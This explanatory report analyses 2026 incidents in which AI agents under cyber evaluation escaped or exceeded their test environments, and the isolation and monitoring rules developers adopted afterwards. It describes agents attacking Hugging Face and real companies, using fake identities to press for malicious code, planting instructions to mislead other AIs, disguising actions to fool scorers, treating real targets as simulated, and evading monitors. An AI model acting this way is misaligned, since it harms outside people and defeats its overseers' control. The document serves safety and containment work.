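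The same problem had appeared in May. One of the first agents to attack the shared service was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not open. Another, which left an early message asking for help, needed a missing database. OpenAI had not meant to set either task without the necessary files. It later found that such probing increased during training, partly because agents sometimes succeeded this way and were rewarded.

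A developer needs to keep some unsolved tasks in its tests, because a new model solving one is clear evidence of a jump in ability. Large token budgets also help reveal such jumps. But an agent stuck on a task is more likely to look for a way out of the test environment, and a large budget gives it more time to do so. A developer that puts more effort into elicitation therefore needs stronger isolation.

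Having experts check which tasks are possible would also help, as would giving agents an accepted way to report broken ones. OpenAI is now training models to recognise such tasks and stop or ask for clarification. This training should make the models safer to test, though a model that gives up too easily could seem less capable than it is.

### The outside assessment

Wijk and colleagues published their assessment on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they reviewed a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

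OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues disagree with this too. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI comes closer to this view in its shorter summary, where it acknowledges that many agents continued the attack after they had the correct flags. Better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that were looking for information about the scoring, and they might have targeted almost any system connected with the test.

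The two accounts also disagree about how far the agents managed to falsify the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious attempts to deceive the automated scorer, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the records its scorers and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one given to the investigators. Either way, a developer should store test records where the model cannot alter them.

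The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion was not unusual, although the scale of the intrusion may have been. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anthropic's models had also reached real systems during tests. OpenAI, however, calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events.

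OpenAI also points to agents that recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join. Wijk and colleagues found that this was uncommon. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some time before the attack, more than 90% joined in, often after acknowledging in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Luck limited the damage somewhat. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stopped, and the investigators could not find out why.

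The assessment has important limits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, though the investigators said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. There were so many records that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators noted that it made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

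They also agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards, its response or its planned changes. OpenAI is therefore the only source on why the June run continued and why tests resumed on July 7, and it explains little about either decision. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) criticises the technical report for saying little about decision-making and safety culture. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) emphasises the chances OpenAI missed and the limits of the investigation. These criticisms are fair, though OpenAI admits that some early signs should have prompted a faster response and says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

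### New rules for isolating and stopping tests

OpenAI now bars high-risk research workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. It also requires two independent layers of network isolation around them, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to let a model out. This is a better response to what happened in July than fixing each flaw separately, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing in advance which flaws a model can find. OpenAI added more restrictions in August while testing Astra.

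OpenAI staff must also now pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody judged it necessary to stop. OpenAI is also clarifying who has the authority to stop a run or approve restarting it, and which teams must be told about signs of misaligned behaviour.

The new alerts come largely from monitors that read a model's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its internal coding work and on many training runs, but not on the July tests. The monitors do not block hacking requests, so OpenAI could have used them in the tests without making the models appear less capable. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat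 optimistic, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The July agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and a model that concealed its intentions would be harder to catch.

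## Tests by outside evaluators: Anthropic's partner and the UK institute

OpenAI ran its July tests on its own systems. Developers also give their models to outside evaluators, who often work with reduced safeguards and build their own test environments, so the developer has to rely on isolation that someone else set up. This went wrong in two places in 2026. At Irregular, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, the models had internet access, although both companies believed they did not. AISI gave its agents internet access to make its tests realistic, and a small number of them acted against real people and organisations.

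### An open connection at Irregular

Anthropic began reviewing its past hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which models entered real organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that these incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

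In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's network. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not limit where it could search. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet. The models therefore did not have to break out of a sandbox, which OpenAI's models had done. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company behind that website.

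The review missed an incident from January. Anthropic had many transcripts and wanted to disclose its findings quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant ones. The agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it dealt with signs that the target was real |
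|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet investigated this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Reasoned that the internet it had reached was simulated |
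| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company unrelated to the test | Eventually concluded that the company was real, and stopped |

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time it published its first report, and neither had detected the activity.

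These incidents should have been easy to detect. If an environment is designed to have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a sign that something is wrong. But nobody was watching for such connections, because both companies trusted the configuration. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on this single layer of defence.

The missed incident also suggests that Anthropic had no reliable record of which tests could reach the internet. To find out whether it had overlooked anything else, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Checking and recording each environment's connections before the tests would have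 taken much less work.

The January model was an early checkpoint, so Anthropic had exposed outsiders to an unassessed model without knowing it. The tests ran on separate infrastructure, which protected Anthropic's sensitive systems and customer data but not the rest of the internet.

### Internet access by design at AISI

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* dates AISI's tests to July 25–28. They therefore began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with one it already used, and ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. It kept the agents in virtual machines, separate from its other systems, but left the internet open so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous hacking requests.

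According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. The actions were of four main kinds:

- trying to get malicious code into a public software project, and using fake identities to press for its approval
- contacting real people to deceive them or get them to run harmful code
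- planting instructions meant to mislead other AI systems
- leaving messages and accounts online for other agents to use

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they do not show how often a run goes wrong. The figures in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) are more useful for this. Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and Sol did so in one of 35. The rate at Irregular looks much lower, with six affected runs out of 141,006, but it is not comparable because Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test and includes runs in which a model merely could have reached the internet.

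The attempt to insert malicious code failed because the project's human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some of the other actions had limited effects. It also wrote that several actions had come close to succeeding and that their failure had depended on people being vigilant.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluators began examining the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI's discovery was much faster than Anthropic's, but the behaviour had still gone on for up to three days. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because it had no monitoring designed to follow the test. An agent with less conspicuous traffic might have continued for longer.

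AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, less capable models, and says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. In effect, it had set the isolation level for the test and kept it for each new model. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it instructed to attack computer systems had the most freedom to reach them. Open access made sense for these tests because hackers use the internet, but it meant that AISI was relying on the models to stay within the exercise.

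The agents had no instructions to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, which AISI says had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve without exceeding its scope. As in OpenAI's tests, the apparent lack of a legitimate solution probably encouraged the agents to look for others. But it was not the only cause, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

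Internet access also undermined the separation between runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Even if the virtual machines were well isolated from one another, agents could share work through an outside website. This makes the tests less safe and their results less reliable, since a later agent may do better because of what an earlier one left.

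Both models had been assessed by then. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners in June, and OpenAI had published its full assessment of Sol on July 9. Yet AISI reports that it had not anticipated the kind or severity of the behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found in the Irregular transcripts. A completed assessment is therefore not enough to justify weaker isolation when testing a model with reduced safeguards, because it may describe the model's capabilities accurately but miss how the model will behave after many hours on a hard task.

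### Rerunning the models with different evidence

In its July report, Anthropic considered the Irregular incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. It argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation because the prompt said so, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. The distinction matters for isolation, because accurate prompts would solve much of the problem if the models had simply been misinformed.

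Anthropic later changed its mind. It edited the evidence in the transcripts and reran the models from various points. Clearer evidence that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence without the rest of the transcript, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also admitted that it should not have relied only on what the models had written to make such strong claims about what they believed.

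The research model's decision to stop was weak evidence of better judgement, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better to information about permission, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also built a new simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which a model could solve the task only by exceeding its scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is a considerable improvement, but not one that a tester who runs a model thousands of times can rely on. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave better on the real internet than they did in this test.

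AISI did a similar experiment on its own incident, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During a long task, an agent summarises its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, while another system simulated the results of its actions. They also asked the model separately whether the attack would be harmful and whether it was within the scope of the test.

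With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit instruction helped far more than the evidence did, but the model would still be expected to attack in about 12 of every 100 runs that reached the same point. With only 25 samples, the true rate could be several times lower or more than twice as high.

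Mythos 5 was the worst of the models AISI tested, but six of the seven in this experiment often continued an attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. An evaluator therefore cannot find out how a model will behave by asking it about a situation beforehand. The models considered real-world harm in their written reasoning in 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model.

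The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in this experiment, but the researchers think this may partly be because it more often suspected it was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often for them to be confident in the results. As models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in a simulation becomes weaker evidence that an evaluator can safely connect them to the internet.

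The same reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor a model. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it first disclosed. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught such behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted its arguments that the environment was simulated. This makes the search of 481 million transcripts slightly less reassuring, since a Claude model judged the ones that the first scan flagged. However, that review did find the Mythos 5 incident again, which is the most important known case.

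Anthropic found no single cause for this behaviour, but it suspects that flawed training contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or could have rewarded it. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model before this training did not go nearly as far. A developer that finds widespread cheating during training therefore has a reason to isolate the model more strictly in its first tests, whatever its scores on hacking benchmarks.

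### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside evaluators after the incidents. It resumed them once it had drawn up a set of practices, published on August 31, and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. It says it also follows these practices internally. Anthropic says it treats hacking tests so strictly because they favour agents that persistently look for ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear.

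By default, the tests should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox should connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys to that service should be stored outside the sandbox. This prevents a model from acting on real systems even if it has misunderstood its situation or is willing to cause harm. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first have to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

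The evaluator should verify this isolation before every evaluation, because a check made only during setup would not catch later changes. At Irregular, a single check of whether the machines could reach an outside address might have been enough to prevent the incidents.

Before starting, the evaluator should also have the model look for flaws in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A sandbox may be configured exactly as intended and still contain a flaw that only the model can find, as OpenAI discovered. Because this check is itself risky, Anthropic wants it done without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model fails to escape, that is only modest evidence that it won't escape in thousands of later runs, so Anthropic recommends that evaluators run the check at length.

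Evaluators should confirm that every task has a solution, because agents often look for other targets when the intended one is offline or the task is impossible. This takes effort, especially for hard tasks that no model has solved, but it also improves the results, because failing an impossible task is no evidence that a model lacks the skill.

Anthropic also asks evaluators to state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase the limits as instructions. For example, the prompt should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. If the model is told it has no access but does, it may conclude that the real systems it encounters are simulated. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if a fault in the environment gives the model access. AISI's experiment suggests that such an instruction would prevent many attacks,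 but not all.

Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. If the model exceeds its scope, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. Reviewing the run afterwards would usually be too late. The harmful software that Mythos 5 released at Irregular was available for only about an hour, but it ran on 15 systems in that time. The evaluator should give the monitor the scope, so that it can check the model's actions against fixed limits. The model's own account of its situation should then be less likely to mislead the monitor.

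A monitor that stops too many harmless runs could make a model seem less capable than it is. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting stopped runs separately instead of counting them as failures. They could also repeat a stopped run after confirming that the alarm was false.

### How AISI rebuilt its tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It committed to tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs its tests before resuming the evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency. AISI had finished the first phase of the work and could resume most of its testing that week, about two months after the incident.

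AISI's cyber tests no longer include internet access by default, and staff must justify it for each test. Before July, an open connection was usual, and someone would have had to argue that a new model was too dangerous for it. Apparently nobody did so in time. AISI has also had to build controls that allow access to only part of the internet when a test needs a connection.

The new monitoring follows each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. AISI has also committed to additional checks that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it in the intended way. It designs its tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

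AISI and Anthropic adopted similar rules in response to different mistakes. Irregular's environment was supposed to have the right level of isolation, so the most useful addition there was a check that the isolation was actually in place. AISI already knew exactly what its agents could reach, so it needed a rule that made someone reconsider that access whenever a more capable model arrived.

### More evaluators, more environments to secure

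Letting fewer outsiders test models, or giving them only the version with full safeguards, would be the simplest way to avoid such incidents, but it would make the tests much less informative because refusals hide what a model can do. IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* argued in 2024 that outside evaluators need sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources to examine a model effectively. Anthropic values its partners for offering more varied test environments than it could build alone.

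The investigations that followed the incidents needed even deeper access. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the models' complete written reasoning, which developers do not normally show to users. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group worked with redacted versions. Similar arrangements could help in ordinary testing, because not everyone working on an evaluation needs the model version with the fewest safeguards.

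Each additional evaluator, however, brings another environment that someone can misconfigure. As a hypothetical example, suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of making a serious error that nobody notices. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten evaluators makes one is about 40%. If checks before each test reduce the risk to 1% per evaluator, the combined chance falls to about 10%, which is still twice the risk from a single evaluator that does not check. A developer that adds evaluators therefore also has to require more of each one.

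The problem remains even if developers use only a few specialised firms, because one firm may work for several developers. Irregular has also tested a model for OpenAI, and Meta had its own incident at Irregular. A developer that discovers a fault at a shared evaluator should therefore tell the evaluator's other clients quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents.

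A developer could instead require outside evaluators to run their tests on the developer's systems. There would be fewer environments to secure, and the developer could monitor them all in the same way. But OpenAI's July tests ran on its own systems and did more damage than those at Irregular or AISI, so developers are not obviously better at isolation. Evaluators would also lose some independence, because the developer could watch their methods and might control which tools they can use.

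Conditions for partners raise a milder version of the same concern, because a developer that decides who may test its model, and on what terms, could use security as a reason to keep out a critical evaluator or forbid an inconvenient test. Nothing in Anthropic's list appears designed to do this, and most of the conditions would make sense for any evaluator. The exception for tests that need the internet is the most open to this kind of misuse, since the evaluator has to work out with Anthropic whether such a test is safe enough to run.

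Even a government institute like AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models that AISI had reportedly not been able to test. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to hold the models back until US authorities had tested them. A US official said this was standing policy for American companies' new models and did not mention the July incident. But an evaluator that depends on goodwill takes a risk when it reports its own failures, as AISI did within a week of discovering the incident. Other evaluators will be less willing to do the same if they expect to lose access.

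The trade-off is less severe for some tests. A model that answers questions about biology needs neither hacking tools nor an internet connection, so a developer can let many outsiders run such a test without adding much risk of this kind. The risk comes mainly from agents with reduced safeguards, large token budgets and instructions to attack something. A developer could reserve those tests for evaluators that have demonstrated strong isolation and live monitoring, and help others reach that standard. At first, this would produce fewer independent results on hacking, which is a real loss because these are the tests in which an outsider is most likely to find something the developer missed.

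## OpenAI's Astra: tightening security while testing continued

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High, the lower of two cybersecurity thresholds in its safety framework. This in effect set a default for models it had not yet assessed. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, its models' success rate in capture-the-flag hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Eight months after the announcement, OpenAI was testing Astra, which turned out to reach the higher threshold, Critical.

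### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework sets capability thresholds in areas such as biology and hacking, and attaches safeguards to each. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

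- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. A High model is dangerous mainly because it helps many people attack more targets, so most of the danger begins when outsiders get access. A Critical model could break into well-defended systems on its own even if it were never released, and the developer's systems are the first within its reach.

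The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made a similar distinction, with one threshold for deployment and another for further training, which thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. It also called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary from the time. That is a much shorter step than the fourfold increase in Anthropic's 2025 policy. But OpenAI's duty to protect a model during development still depended on a test result.

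### From the first warning to release

OpenAI had already stopped some work on its newest models when it got its first strong results for Astra. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, it paused the use of its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

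| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | Work on hold | Work going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Could not rule out Critical | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Work that met them |
| August 18 | Possibly Critical | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| August 28 | Possibly Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which restarted that day |
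| September 1 | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| September 3 | Critical, with safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient | | Public release |

OpenAI evaluated Astra over a few days, reached its conclusion on the night of August 6, and acted the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. The company also promised to recommend security controls to outside evaluators for their riskier tests. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI increased protection because of a result it could not rule out.

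The pause applied to individual activities, so OpenAI could keep testing Astra in environments that met the new requirements. Stopping everything would have been safer in the short term, but OpenAI could not then have found out whether the model was Critical. However, the safety of this arrangement depended on the checks on each environment, and a month earlier the company had restarted its cyber tests behind a barrier that soon failed again.

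OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how work resumed. Engineers first restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then examined each workload. Some could continue under the new controls, while others needed changes. By August 18, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for all work involving Astra, models specialised in hacking, or anything else cyber-related. A significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to the new environments.

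Safety and alignment research had priority in the move. This order is sensible because the research produces evidence about whether other work can safely resume. But safety work can include some of the riskiest experiments, such as tests that try to provoke a model into attacking its surroundings, so calling an experiment safety work doesn't justify isolating it less.

The large reinforcement learning run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for its training environment, and announced four days later that Astra was Critical. The confirmation should have made little difference to how OpenAI protected the run, because the company had already been treating the model as possibly Critical for three weeks.

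To settle the question, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments, Astra built complete attacks against a well-defended browser and operating system, which Sol had not managed on its own. AISI's later tests on a simulated company network supported the Critical rating.

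### Monitoring, pausing and their cost

OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the full course of its work. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the problem looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to either show that the alert is false or pause the activity.

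Together, the two periods allow up to an hour between detection and a pause, not counting the time detection takes. In the Irregular tests, harmful software ran on 15 real systems in about that time. Monitoring with this delay can limit an incident, but isolation has to prevent damage in the first few minutes.

OpenAI estimates that when it monitors inference (running the model), the computing power needed rises by roughly 20%. The figure varies a lot between workloads. The total for a whole training run rises by less, because some of the computing power goes into updating the weights. For example, if a run spends 60% of its computing power on inference and OpenAI monitors all of it, monitoring would add about 12% to the total. That is a considerable increase for a company that is usually short of computing power, but not a prohibitive one.

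The cost of pausing is harder to determine. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a total. Experts cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* estimate that the computing power for investigating the July intrusion alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. Delaying a leading model could easily cost more than that in lost sales. Forlini also reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

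On September 20, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they did not end the run for another two and a half hours. Detection was far faster than in July. If the alert was of the highest priority, however, the response took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for such alerts in its new rules a month earlier. The isolation had also failed again, and OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers.

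OpenAI has since made part of the response automatic. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Once someone orders a research workload to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, since most of the delay in September came after people were looking at the alert.

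### The speed of the release

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical and two days after confirming that it was. Anthropic took about nine weeks from restricting Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5. Like Anthropic, OpenAI limited the most dangerous uses to a smaller group. It initially gave a few testers access for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend that access later through a programme for defenders.

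The evidence for releasing Astra came largely from comparisons with Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from its July benchmark and gave the models a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

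These are large improvements, but the zero is less reassuring because AISI found that Astra recognised simulations so often that its good behaviour in them was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI was therefore releasing a model that was both more dangerous and harder to monitor, and relying more on the model's alignment to compensate.

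Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause before the release a positive sign. Toner argued that pacing does not require a fixed delay, but that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. By this measure, four weeks could be adequate if the work was finished. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and thought OpenAI would otherwise have lost more of its researchers. But Freedman also expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

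Forlini was more sceptical. In August, OpenAI had not yet published its technical report on the July intrusion, so it was difficult to tell whether the new controls were adequate. Others worried about the restrictions on Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that limiting the model's hacking abilities would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to repair their systems. A longer delay would have prevented more of this work.

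Events in September strengthened the critics' case. Three weeks after the release, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models, and it also paused evaluations and any use of those models with tools. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses. The incidents suggest that when OpenAI decided Astra was ready, it still did not fully know what its agents had been doing. They do not prove that the August controls were inadequate, because they predate some of those controls.

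On September 28, OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The research model that led the July intrusion had also been persistent. The delay is some evidence that OpenAI's release decisions were not a formality.

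### What protected Astra before August 7

Astra was probably capable of Critical-level attacks before OpenAI's few days of testing, so it had presumably been running for some time, perhaps weeks, under protection chosen for a weaker model.

Under the December planning rule, OpenAI was to prepare for High, and the framework requires safeguards for a High model before release. The rule therefore prepared the company to launch High models, which it first did in February, but not to contain a Critical model during training. Planning for High was cautious when models were still below that level. Once Sol had reached High, the next model could plausibly reach Critical, so planning for High meant assuming no further progress.

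Monitoring was also incomplete. The July tests had shown that OpenAI did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had tools. The company's compliance policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was also of little use at this stage. It was written to satisfy Californian and EU rules, and covers models that the company has released, but only "in some cases" internal models that might get around human oversight.

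OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how a different model, trained for long tasks, failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had missed. When staff noticed the problems, OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. Responding after a failure is reasonable when staff can see and undo the model's unwanted actions. It is much riskier with a model that can attack well-defended systems, because the first failure may affect someone outside the company.

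Astra's strongest protection in the two weeks before August 7 was the pause that OpenAI imposed because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Astra was not involved in that attack, but the pause applied to OpenAI's leading models in general. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that in the week of August 7, OpenAI staff told a security conference that they were deliberately slowing research to improve security. If the intrusion had gone unnoticed, or happened two months later, OpenAI might well have run Astra's hacking tests in the old environment.

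Some of the August rules would protect a future model earlier. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. Staff can usually judge this from how the model was built and a few early scores, without waiting for a full hacking assessment. OpenAI also encrypts checkpoints of Astra and similar models and requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. But the broadest requirement, to monitor Astra whenever it used tools for any purpose, came only after the August 7 result.

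### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the safety case as the eventual goal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use similar documents, and OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its arguments as rigorous as theirs.

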